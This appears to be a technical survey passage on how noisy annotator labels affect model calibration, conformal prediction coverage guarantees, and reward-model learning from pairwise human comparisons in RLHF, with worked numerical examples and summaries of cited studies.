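A calibration plot, the usual check, does not detect the problem. It groups inputs by score and compares each group's average score with its share of 1s. If those 1s come from the same annotators, a model that outputs η̃ looks perfectly calibrated at any flip rate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that the true calibration error is not generally identified from one annotator's labels, even if that annotator's flip rates are constant within each class.

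Trying to improve calibration can therefore make it worse. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides a model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. Engineers choose T to fit a held-out set of labelled examples.

In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) trained networks on clean medical images, then replaced 20% of the held-out labels with random wrong ones. The table shows the average gap between confidence and true accuracy, in percentage points, for a ResNet-50.

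| Images | Accuracy | No scaling | Scaled on clean labels | Scaled on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |

Scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling on all three datasets. A short calculation explains the result for skin lesions, which have seven classes. The network's accuracy on the noisy labels should be about

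0.8 × 0.911 + (0.2/6) × 0.089 ≈ 0.73.

The network is about 91% confident and 91% accurate, but its accuracy appears to be only 73% when measured against the noisy labels. Temperature scaling corrects for this apparent overconfidence by lowering the confidence to about 73%, which is 18 points too low. In Penso's experiments, the chosen temperature rose steadily with the noise level. A version of the method that was given the noise rate kept the gap between confidence and accuracy to 1.5–3.0 points for these three networks.

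Combining several annotators' labels by majority vote can instead make a model too confident. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated three clusters of points. Annotators always agreed on the outer two but split 70 to 30 on the middle one, so the majority label there was always the same. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels gave T = 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against individual annotators' labels.

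Tao and colleagues count this as a failure because they treat disagreement as real ambiguity, which makes 70% the right confidence for the middle cluster. If the 30% minority had made mistakes instead, the majority label would be the truth, the right confidence would be 100%, and scaling would have improved the model. The labels are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether scaling helped or did harm.

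*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that a model is not meaningfully calibrated if it is confident where annotators are evenly split. If label noise is class-symmetric with a rate below one half, the same conclusion follows for an exactly even split between two classes, but not for uneven splits such as 70–30.

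## What do prediction sets guarantee when the calibration labels are noisy?

A model can give a set of possible answers instead of just one, such as "cat or dog" for a blurred photograph. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose these sets so that they contain the correct answer with a specified probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, but noise in the labels weakens it. It then applies only to the label an annotator would record, which may be wrong.

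### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. With 999 such examples and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y seems wrong for input x. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its label.
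3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit, the set is {cat, dog}.

This works because the new example comes from the same population as the 999 calibration examples, so its score, computed with its correct label, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is at most 900, which happens with probability 90%. In general, with n calibration examples and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If no scores tie, the coverage is between 1 − α and 1 −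 α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not assume that the model is accurate, so a poor model still reaches 90% coverage, but with larger sets. The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs and all calibration sets that could have been drawn. Coverage can therefore be much lower than 90% for some kinds of input.

### Recorded coverage and true coverage

When the calibration labels are noisy, the ranking argument still applies to the recorded labels. If an annotator labelled the new input in the same way as the calibration examples, the set would contain that label at least 90% of the time. The recorded coverage is the probability that the set contains the annotator's label, and the true coverage is the probability that it contains the true label.

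Coverage of the true labels and coverage of the recorded labels can differ only on examples whose recorded label is wrong. The difference is therefore at most the share of wrong labels, whatever the pattern of errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the prediction sets cover 90% of the recorded labels, they cover between 85% and 95% of the true labels.

For two classes and class-symmetric noise, we can work out the difference exactly. If a set contains both labels, which amounts to abstaining, it covers the true and the recorded label with certainty. An empty set covers neither. Only sets with a single label matter. The set {1} has a true coverage of η(x) and a recorded coverage of η̃(x), and the centred equation from the beginning gives

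η(x) − η̃(x) = 2f(x) (η(x) − 1/2).

The true coverage of a single-label set is higher than its recorded coverage by 2f|η − 1/2| if the set contains the Bayes classifier's label, and lower by the same amount if it contains the other label. For example, with η = 0.9 and f = 0.25, the set {1} covers 90% of true labels but 70% of recorded ones, while {0} covers 10% of true labels and 30% of recorded ones.

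Conformal prediction is therefore safe under this kind of noise if every single-label set contains the Bayes classifier's label. This holds if the model always gives the more common recorded label the lower score, which requires learning only the one-half boundary.

We still cannot tell how much the true coverage exceeds the target, because the excess depends on the unknown flip rate. If the recorded coverage is 90% and no set is empty, the noisy labels are compatible with any true coverage from 90% to 100%.

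### When noise makes the sets too large

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which coverage of the true label reaches the target with any number of classes. The most general condition is that, for every threshold, the share of scores at or below it is no larger for recorded labels than for true labels. Recorded labels then tend to have higher scores, so noisy calibration tends to produce a higher threshold and larger sets.

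This condition is hard to check because the scores of the true labels are unknown. For classification, they therefore give a more concrete version with three parts:

- at every input, the noise moves each class probability no further from 1/K, where K is the number of classes;
- the noise keeps the classes in the same order at every input;
- each set contains the classes most likely to be recorded.

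This is enough because the noise can only lower the probability of classes whose true probability is above 1/K, and can only raise it for those below 1/K. If a set contains only classes above 1/K, the noise cannot raise its coverage. Otherwise, because the set contains the most likely classes, every class outside it has a true probability of at most 1/K, so the noise cannot lower the total probability outside the set. In both cases, the true coverage is at least as high as the recorded coverage. Evenly spread errors with a flip rate below (K − 1)/K satisfy the conditions on the noise, even if the rate varies between inputs.

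Einbinder and colleagues tested calibration with noisy labels on CIFAR-10H. They calibrated with one of the roughly 50 labels for each image and treated the majority vote as the truth. About 5% of the single labels were wrong. With a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true label about 93% of the time.

The model's accuracy makes this figure plausible. Its top class matched 93% of the majority labels and 90% of the single labels, so a set containing only that class would have a true coverage of 93% and a recorded coverage of 90%.

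They also studied images that can have several correct labels, where the aim is to limit the share of correct labels that the prediction set misses. In one test, they combined photographs from CIFAR-100N into grids of four. Although roughly 40% of the labels were wrong, the share of correct labels missed stayed within every limit they tried. The label errors did not satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, so those assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

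### When the sets cover too little

Noise can also make labels easier to predict, which makes the sets too small. For example, among 1,000 patients with η = 0.12, annotators who miss 30% of pneumonia cases and raise no false alarms record 84 cases instead of 120. The set {healthy} then contains the recorded label for 91.6% of patients, which meets a 90% target, but it contains the true label for only 88%. With correct labels, {healthy} would have missed the target, and calibration would have added "pneumonia" to the sets.

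Einbinder and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels. With a 90% target, true coverage was about 94% when the errors were spread evenly, but it fell below the target when the rarest classes were mislabeled as the most common one. They consider the second kind of error plausible in medicine, where annotators may mistake rare abnormal cases for normal ones. A score that adds up the model's probabilities from its top class down to the label in question lost less coverage than a score of one minus the label's probability.

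Class-symmetric noise can also make measured coverage too high if the model is wrong where the labels are noisiest. Suppose there are two classes, the input determines the true label, and the model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95 for every image. On 85% of images, the model and the annotators are always right. On the other 15%, the model always prefers the wrong label, and the annotators record that label 40% of the time. Sets containing only the preferred label then meet a 90% target on the recorded labels, with coverage of 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 91%, but they contain the true label for only 85% of images.

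The annotators are right more often than wrong on every image here, so the noisy labels identify the correct boundary. The failure occurs because the model has not learned that boundary. More calibration data would not help, although retraining the model might.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that whenever the distribution of recorded labels differs from that of true labels, some score gives lower true coverage with noisy calibration than with clean calibration. With enough noise, the drop in coverage can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that for any score that meets certain conditions, some pattern of noise breaks the coverage guarantee.

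The final paper advises that users can feel safe if they can rule out noise that makes labels less variable. Users cannot rule this out from the noisy labels alone. The paper's first version, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), was less careful and argued that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases.

### Correcting for known error rates

Sesia, Wang and Tong (*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, 2024) measure exactly how much label noise changes coverage. They set a separate threshold for each class, using only the calibration examples recorded as that class. Without noise, this guarantees label-conditional coverage, meaning that among inputs whose true class is k, at least 90% of the prediction sets contain k.

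For a threshold t, their coverage inflation factor is

Δk(t) is the share of inputs with a score for class k of at most t among those truly in class k, minus the same share among those recorded as k.

The true coverage for class k is at least 1 − α plus the average of Δk at the chosen threshold. If no scores tie, the coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nk + 1), where nk is the number of calibration examples recorded as k. This holds for any kind of noise. The sets are larger than necessary when the average is positive and may cover too little when it is negative.

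To estimate the factor from noisy data, Sesia and colleagues assume class-dependent noise. Inputs recorded as k are then a mixture of the true classes in fixed proportions. Suppose 90% of X-rays recorded as pneumonia really show it, and 95% of those recorded as healthy are healthy. At the chosen threshold, "pneumonia" appears in the sets for 90% of the X-rays recorded as pneumonia and 22% of those recorded as healthy. Let a and b be the corresponding shares for the truly sick and the truly healthy. Then

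0.9a + 0.1b = 0.90 and 0.05a + 0.95b = 0.22,

which gives a = 0.98 and b = 0.18. The sets contain "pneumonia" for 98% of patients who have it, so the inflation factor is 0.08. The method lowers the threshold until the estimated true coverage is 90%, plus a margin for estimation error.

This guarantee does not require the model to rank the classes correctly, unlike the safety result for uncorrected sets. Another version of the method uses a confidence range for the mixing proportions when they are uncertain. On CIFAR-10H, the corrected sets were smaller than the standard ones and still reached the 90% target, although real annotators' errors probably depend on the image.

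### A formula based on set size

The calculation is simpler if errors are uniform. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, assume that a random label replaces the true one with probability ε. All K classes are equally likely, including the true one. A set of size m contains a random label with probability m/K. Averaging over inputs gives

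recorded coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × (mean set size / K).

We can observe the recorded coverage and the mean set size, so if ε is known, we can solve for the true coverage. With 10 classes, ε = 0.1, a recorded coverage of 90% and a mean set size of 1.5,

true coverage = (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.15) / 0.9 ≈ 98.3%.

In this example, 9% of labels are wrong, because one in ten replacement labels is correct by chance. The sets are much larger than a 90% target requires. With smaller sets that contained one class on average, a recorded coverage of 82% would be enough for a true coverage of 90%.

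By the formula, when ε = 0.2, uncorrected sets with 90% recorded coverage must contain at least half the classes on average, because even perfect true coverage contributes only 80 percentage points. Experiments by Penso and colleagues match this. The table shows the average number of classes per set for a 90% target with ε = 0.2, using one minus the model's probability as the score.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Noisy labels, corrected |
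|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 3.8 | 98.3 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.6 | 501.3 | 3.6 |

An average set size below one means that some sets are empty. A doctor would learn almost nothing from a list of half the possible diagnoses, even if it nearly always contained the right one.

The correction depends on the noise rate being right. If the true ε is 0.1 but the user assumes 0.15, the formula overstates the true coverage and the threshold is too low. With 10 classes and sets that contain one class on average, the true coverage is about 86% instead of 90%. Penso and colleagues suggest estimating the rate during training when it is unknown, but noisy labels alone do not identify even a constant flip rate.

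In some applications the noise is deliberate, so its rate is known. Penso, Goldberger and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy*, consider people who randomise their own labels before sharing them, so nobody can be sure of any individual's true label. In one standard scheme with 10 classes and a privacy setting of 4, each person reports the true label with probability e⁴/(9 + e⁴), or about 86%, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. These errors are uniform by design, so the formula applies exactly.

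Similar corrections exist for online prediction and regression. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects a method that updates its threshold after every new label, but only for uniform noise with a known rate. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) predict age from X-rays after adding random errors to the recorded ages. With a target of 90%, uncorrected intervals contained the true age about 96% of the time for chest X-rays and 94% for hand X-rays. Correcting with the right noise level brought both close to 90%, but assuming too much noise lowered the figure for chest X-rays to 88.5%.

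### The cost of a finite calibration set

These corrections estimate the true coverage from a limited number of examples. To guarantee the target anyway, each method adds a safety margin to it. For uniform noise, the margin that Penso and colleagues derive is

Δ = [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)] × √(log(4/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of calibration examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the calibration set was unrepresentative. The table compares margins for ε = 0.2, in percentage points. Its last column is for a 2024 method by Clarkson and colleagues.

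| Dataset | Classes | Calibration images | Penso and colleagues | Sesia and colleagues | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 8.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 38.2 | 17.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1.9 | 46.6 | 17.7 |

Adding a margin of more than 10 points to a 90% target raises it above 100%, so every set must contain every class. This happens on three of the four datasets with Sesia and colleagues' method and on two with Clarkson and colleagues'. Penso and colleagues' margin does not depend on the number of classes, but this holds only for uniform noise. They report that when errors favour particular classes and there are many classes, none of the available margins is useful.

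The margin in the first method column guarantees coverage for 99.9% of individual calibration sets, while the other two guarantee it only on average over calibration sets. All three margins appear larger than necessary, since the corrected sets in these experiments had a true coverage of between 89.3% and 90.1% with no margin.

### When errors depend on the input

The corrections can fail if some inputs are harder to label than others of the same class. Suppose there are 10 classes, and annotators correctly label all of the clear photographs, which make up 75% of the total. For the other 25%, which are blurred, a random label replaces the true one 40% of the time. The average replacement rate is 10%, as in the earlier example.

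At the original threshold, clear photographs get a set with one class, which is always correct. Blurred photographs get three classes, which include the right one 80% of the time. At a lower threshold, blurred photographs get only one class, which is right 40% of the time.

| Threshold | Recorded coverage | Mean set size | Formula's estimate with ε = 0.1 | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1.5 | 98.3% | 95% |
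| Lowered | 82% | 1.0 | 90.0% | 85% |

The recorded coverage and mean set size at the original threshold are the same as before, but the true coverage is 95% instead of 98.3%. The correction therefore lowers the threshold too far, and coverage falls below the 90% target, which the uncorrected sets met. Like the earlier formula for a classifier's error rate, the correction fails when annotators and model tend to err on the same inputs. Applying it separately to clear and blurred photographs, with replacement rates of 0 and 0.4, would give the right answer.

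Penso and colleagues acknowledge that their noise models exclude errors of this kind. Cohen and colleagues say that work in this area commonly assumes that errors do not depend on the input, given the true label.

A cruder correction needs no such assumption. True and recorded coverage differ by at most the share of wrong labels, so adding that share to the target is always enough. To guarantee 90% true coverage, this correction sets the recorded target at 95% when 5% of the labels are wrong and at 99% when 9% are wrong. When more than 10% are wrong, every set must contain every class. Einbinder and colleagues give a related correction based on the distance between the distributions of true and recorded labels, but they warn that this distance is hard to estimate.

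In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) use information that is available during training but not at prediction time, such as who labelled each X-ray and how long they took. One of their methods, privileged conformal prediction, uses it to weight some calibration examples more than others, to compensate for how corruption has changed the data. The method is valid if the weights are accurate, and Feldman and colleagues show that it can remain valid even when the weights are poorly estimated.

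They also introduce uncertain imputation, which replaces corrupted labels with plausible values and preserves the uncertainty about them, so it does not need the weights. A combined procedure is valid as long as at least one of its component methods is, so the guarantee still holds if one set of assumptions is wrong, but not if all of them are.

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, try to cover the class probabilities themselves. For each input, they produce a set of possible probability vectors, such as every vector within a certain distance of the model's prediction. They calibrate these sets on examples with many annotations, using the share of annotators who chose each class. Without further assumptions, the guarantee covers only these shares.

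To cover the true probabilities, they assume that the noise changes an example's score by less than ε, except with probability δ. Here ε is a distance, not a replacement rate. They then reduce the allowed miss rate from α to (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and raise the threshold by ε. For example, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the allowed miss rate falls to about 5.3%.

The noise may depend on the input, but the user has to choose ε. With many annotators, standard statistical methods can bound the sampling error in their vote shares, but not the errors they have in common. With two classes and class-symmetric noise, the noisy posterior can differ from the clean one by up to the flip rate. So if flip rates can reach 0.2, the margin may have to be about 0.2 in probability, which would often leave both classes as plausible winners. Javanmardi and colleagues describe choosing ε and δ as an open problem in general.

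### Coverage for particular groups

Marginal coverage can hide large differences between groups. In the example with blurred photographs, the original threshold covers the true class for 95% of all photographs but only 80% of blurred ones. The lowered threshold covers it for only 40% of blurred ones. Clean calibration labels would not remove this problem, because a single threshold controls only the average coverage.

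A hospital can measure recorded coverage separately for groups defined by the input, such as patients over 70. If the noise is class-symmetric with flip rates below one half, and every single-label set contains the Bayes classifier's label, the earlier identity applies to each patient. True coverage in each group is then at least as high as recorded coverage, so recorded coverage of 90% among patients over 70 would be reassuring. Recorded coverage of 70% would not prove that the sets cover too few true labels, since label noise could also explain it.

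Coverage is harder to check within groups defined by the true label, because the hospital does not know who belongs to them. If 1% of patients have pneumonia and the rest are healthy, sets that always contain only "healthy" include the true label for 99% of patients but miss every sick patient. A separate threshold for each class prevents this when the labels are correct, but with noisy labels it can make the sets for a rare class very large.

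Suppose annotators recognise every pneumonia case but wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients, they record 100 true cases and 99 false ones. A threshold that puts "pneumonia" in the prediction sets of 90% of these recorded cases must do so for at least 80% of the false ones, even if it does so for every true one. If the wrongly flagged patients are typical of healthy patients, about 80% of all healthy patients also get a set containing "pneumonia". If they look unusually like pneumonia patients, far fewer healthy patients get such a set.

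## What can a reward model recover when comparison errors depend on the reward gap?

Developers of language models usually collect human judgments by showing an annotator two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, rather than asking for a numerical rating. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score responses, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

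Here the input is a pair of responses, the true label is the one with the higher true reward, and the reward gap is the difference between their true rewards. Unless the gap is zero, the true label is certain, so we can still identify the better response if annotators err less than half the time on every pair. If their errors also become rarer as the gap grows, a lower error rate indicates a larger gap.

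### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models assume a particular link between the gap and the annotators' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator chooses response A over response B is

P(A over B) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Annotators choose each response 50% of the time when the reward gap is 0, and they choose the better one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Du and Cai's example has the same noise, except that it depends on the distance from the boundary instead of the reward gap.

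Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator sees that reward plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution gives the Thurstone model, which has a similar curve.

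When we know the curve that relates the reward gap to annotators' choices, we can calculate the gap from how often they choose each response. For a logistic curve, if annotators choose A over B with probability p, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged, so the comparisons determine the rewards except for that constant. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the classic version of this result, which Luce proved in 1959 for choices from menus of any size.

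This model measures reward in units of annotator noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides every gap by a temperature T before applying the curve. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap, so annotators who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so 75% of the time.

The scale of the rewards therefore comes from annotators' mistakes. If annotators never erred, their labels would reveal the order of the responses but not the distances between them. Sun and colleagues' error bound shows the same thing for finite data, since it divides the error in the estimated probability by p(1 − p). An error of one percentage point in p shifts the estimated gap by about 0.04 when the gap is 0, but by about 0.22 when the gap is 3. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, although labels for such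 pairs are also the least accurate.

### Random flips compress the gaps

Now suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that misclicks or inattention flip a random 10% of them. The better response then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8 σ(gap). A developer who ignores the flips and applies the inverse of σ to this probability to estimate the gap gets the values in the last column.

| True gap | Better response wins, no flips | Better response wins, 10% flips | Fitted gap |
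|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |

The better response is still clear in every row. But a gap that was three times as large as another now looks only 2.4 times as large, because random flips shrink the apparent gap most where annotators would otherwise nearly always agree.

The fitted gaps also don't add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 2 above C, then A should be 3 above C. But the fitted gaps for the first two pairs, 0.78 and 1.42, sum to 2.19 before rounding, while the fitted gap between A and C is 1.83. In this example, only a flip rate of 10% makes the three gaps consistent, so someone who trusted the logistic curve could work out the rate from the comparisons alone. They would need many labels for each pair in a connected group of responses, but Sun and colleagues note that RLHF datasets typically compare each response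 with just one other, once.

A known flip rate is easier to handle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. If ε is the flip rate, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × (loss with the recorded label) − ε × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

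Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss with unflipped labels.

The noise rate ε is hard to know. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human comparisons. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things as noise. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards of two responses come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Bradley–Terry annotators pick the better one only 67.5% of the time. About a third of their labels are then "wrong" even if nobody misclicks, and correcting for those errors as if they were random flips would remove the information about scale.

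### What an unknown curve still reveals

The logistic curve is convenient, but we have little reason to think that annotators follow it exactly. A weaker assumption is that the choice probability is an unknown, strictly increasing function of the gap, the same for every pair. A higher choice probability then means a larger gap, so the comparisons rank the gaps as well as the responses.

With enough responses, ranking the gaps is almost as good as measuring them. Suppose the worst response has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. A response that beats the worst exactly as often as it loses to the best is equally far from both, so its reward is 0.5. Repeating this between 0 and 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1, gives the quarter points, and ten rounds of halving divide the scale into steps of about a thousandth. The rewards are therefore determined except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures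 in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions for such a scale to exist in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states the two conditions, writing P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b:

1. P(a, b) ≥ P(a′, b′) exactly when P(a, a′) ≥ P(b, b′).
2. If P(a, b) ≥ π ≥ P(a, c) for some probability π strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option e with P(a, e) = π.

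The first condition must hold if probabilities track reward gaps, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′) can be rearranged into u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′). The second condition requires a rich set of options and guarantees that the halfway response in the construction above exists. Without a rich set, the order of the gaps leaves much about the rewards undetermined. For example, three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3 have the same gap order as three with rewards 0, 1 and 10.

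Random flips at a constant rate are harmless under this weaker assumption, because 0.1 + 0.8 σ(gap) still increases with the gap. The distortion in the table came from using the wrong curve.

Reward gaps are harder to recover when the curve goes flat. In one of Ryan's examples, the choice probability rises with the gap but never exceeds 75%. If three responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.25, and the probability is (1 + gap)/2 up to that cap, the first two each beat the third 75% of the time. Their gaps over the third therefore look equal, although they are 0.75 and 0.55. No utility function satisfies Debreu's representation here. But gaps below 0.5 can still be ranked correctly, and larger ones could be measured through a chain of closely matched responses.

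The assumption that only the gap matters is harder to defend. Economists long held that choices reveal how people rank options but not how strongly they prefer them. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe choice probabilities as one of three routes the philosopher Patrick Suppes considered for getting more than a ranking from choices, but find it unclear whether he took these probabilities to express strength of preference. Choice probabilities can overstate that strength. If two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly every annotator will choose the one without it, and the curve will imply a huge gap where the true one is tiny. Ryan acknowledges a similar limitation, that people rarely choose a transparently worse option, however small the difference.

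The assumption that comparison errors depend on the reward gap is useful for more than recovering scale. As *Time will tell* (2018) explains, it also lets us use a third option to rank two that nobody compared. If A beats C more often than B beats C, then A is better than B. A reward model has to make such inferences constantly, because it scores responses that no annotator has seen.

### Noise that varies by prompt, annotator or pair

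Some prompts are harder to judge than others. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) describes models in which the choice probability depends on the utility gap and on a separate difficulty parameter, and greater difficulty makes choices more random. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt y its own noise scale q(y):

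P(A over B) = σ((rA − rB)/q(y)).

A reward model can recover only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale q. A gap of 2 on a clear coding question with q = 1 and a gap of 6 on an ambiguous medical question with q = 3 both produce 88% agreement.

Differences in reliability between annotators are easier to correct, because two annotators can label the same pair. Suppose one annotator chooses A over B 88% of the time and another 73%. Their scores on the logistic curve are 2 and 1, so the first annotator is twice as reliable, and we can double the second's scores on other pairs to put them on the first's scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that shared comparisons determine the rewards up to a single origin and unit. But the unit may be negative. As with the mirror-image range in classification, the data fit equally well if every reward changes sign and every annotator tends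 to choose the worse response.

If the noise can differ for every pair, the scale of the rewards cannot be recovered. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies each reward gap by the annotator's attention to that pair and adds a default, such as a habit of picking the longer response. If the defaults are zero, any rewards that order each compared pair correctly fit the data, because the attention values can offset changes in the size of the gaps. If the defaults are unrestricted, any rewards fit, even those that order pairs wrongly.

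| The choice probability depends on | What unlimited comparisons fix |
|---|---|
| The gap, through a known curve | Rewards, up to an added constant |
| The gap, through an unknown increasing curve | Rewards, up to origin and unit, if the responses are varied enough |
| The gap divided by a noise scale for each prompt, through a known curve | Rewards within each prompt, in a unit that may differ between prompts |
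| The gap and a noise level for each pair, with errors below one half | Which response in each pair is better |
| The gap, attention and a default for each pair | Nothing |

Methods for noisy comparisons belong in different rows of this table. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) starts from the Bradley–Terry model and adds label flips, using a neural network to estimate a flip probability that depends on the content and on the pair. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a large reward gap with many flips from a small gap with few, so any separation the network achieves comes from its assumptions about the pattern of flips.

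### Every pair right, the ranking wrong

In the fourth row's setting, a Bradley–Terry reward model can put the responses in the wrong order even when the comparisons show which response in each pair is better.

Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. A is correct but technical, so annotators can barely tell that it is better than the others. They choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 90%, so the majority is right about each pair. But with equally many comparisons of each pair, fitting Bradley–Terry gives rewards of about 0.96 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. The model has only one score for each response, and B's 90% win rate against C raises its score more than its 45% win rate against A lowers it.

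This cannot happen if errors depend only on the reward gap. The gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, so annotators would have to choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank any two responses as the true reward does, which they call order consistency, and does not need the right scale. They assume that annotators are more accurate when the reward gap is larger, without specifying the exact relationship, and propose maximising agreement with the annotators' choices. In the example, this objective recovers the correct order A, B, C, which agrees with 68% of labels on average, compared with 65% for B, A, C.

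Agreement is hard to maximise directly, so in practice they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins and use its output as the reward. The classifier treats the two responses in a pair separately. In the example this would again favour B, which wins 67.5% of its comparisons, compared with 57.5% for A. Their assumption excludes such cases, but real annotators may still produce them.

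Their guarantee also requires the learned ordering to agree with more than 85% of the annotators' labels. If annotators pick the better response only 67.5% of the time, as in the calculation above, even a perfect ordering agrees with only 67.5% of their labels. Rewards that vary about three times as much raise this to 84%, which is still too low. The authors suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which tends to produce larger reward gaps and more accurate labels.

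### Asking how strong a preference is

Developers usually cannot observe choice probabilities because most pairs get only one label. Direct information about preference strength can substitute for them. If we know which preferences were stronger than others, we can rank the reward gaps, just as we could from choice probabilities without knowing the curve that relates them to the gaps.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signals such as response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is large. Some people are simply slow, so the method ranks comparisons only within a group, such as those by one annotator. For two comparisons with predicted gaps s1 and s2, where the first preference was stronger, training maximises

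[e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + 1)] × [e^s2 / (e^s2 + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no gap. It pushes both gaps above zero, and the first factor also pushes s1 above s2. If the group has only one comparison, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

On simulated data with response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. The researchers also tested it on real annotations from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each pair of responses, and scored the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response times performed poorly there, possibly because they included the time annotators spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using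 agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

Agreement is the most expensive of these signals because it takes several labels per pair. It is also a rough measurement of the choice probability, so it has the same problem as in the spelling mistake example.

Khorasani and colleagues use stated strengths to separate each prompt's noise scale from its gaps. Their model subtracts a margin m from each gap, larger for stronger preferences, and divides the result by q. Suppose all three comparisons among A, B and C have a margin of 1. The gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to the gap from A to C, so they cancel in

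(score for A over B) + (score for B over C) − (score for A over C) = −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q,

which fixes q. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel as well and q would stay unknown. The general theorem is that known margins fix the noise scale unless they can be written as differences between one number per response. Strength ratings that are perfectly consistent with each other are therefore no help here.

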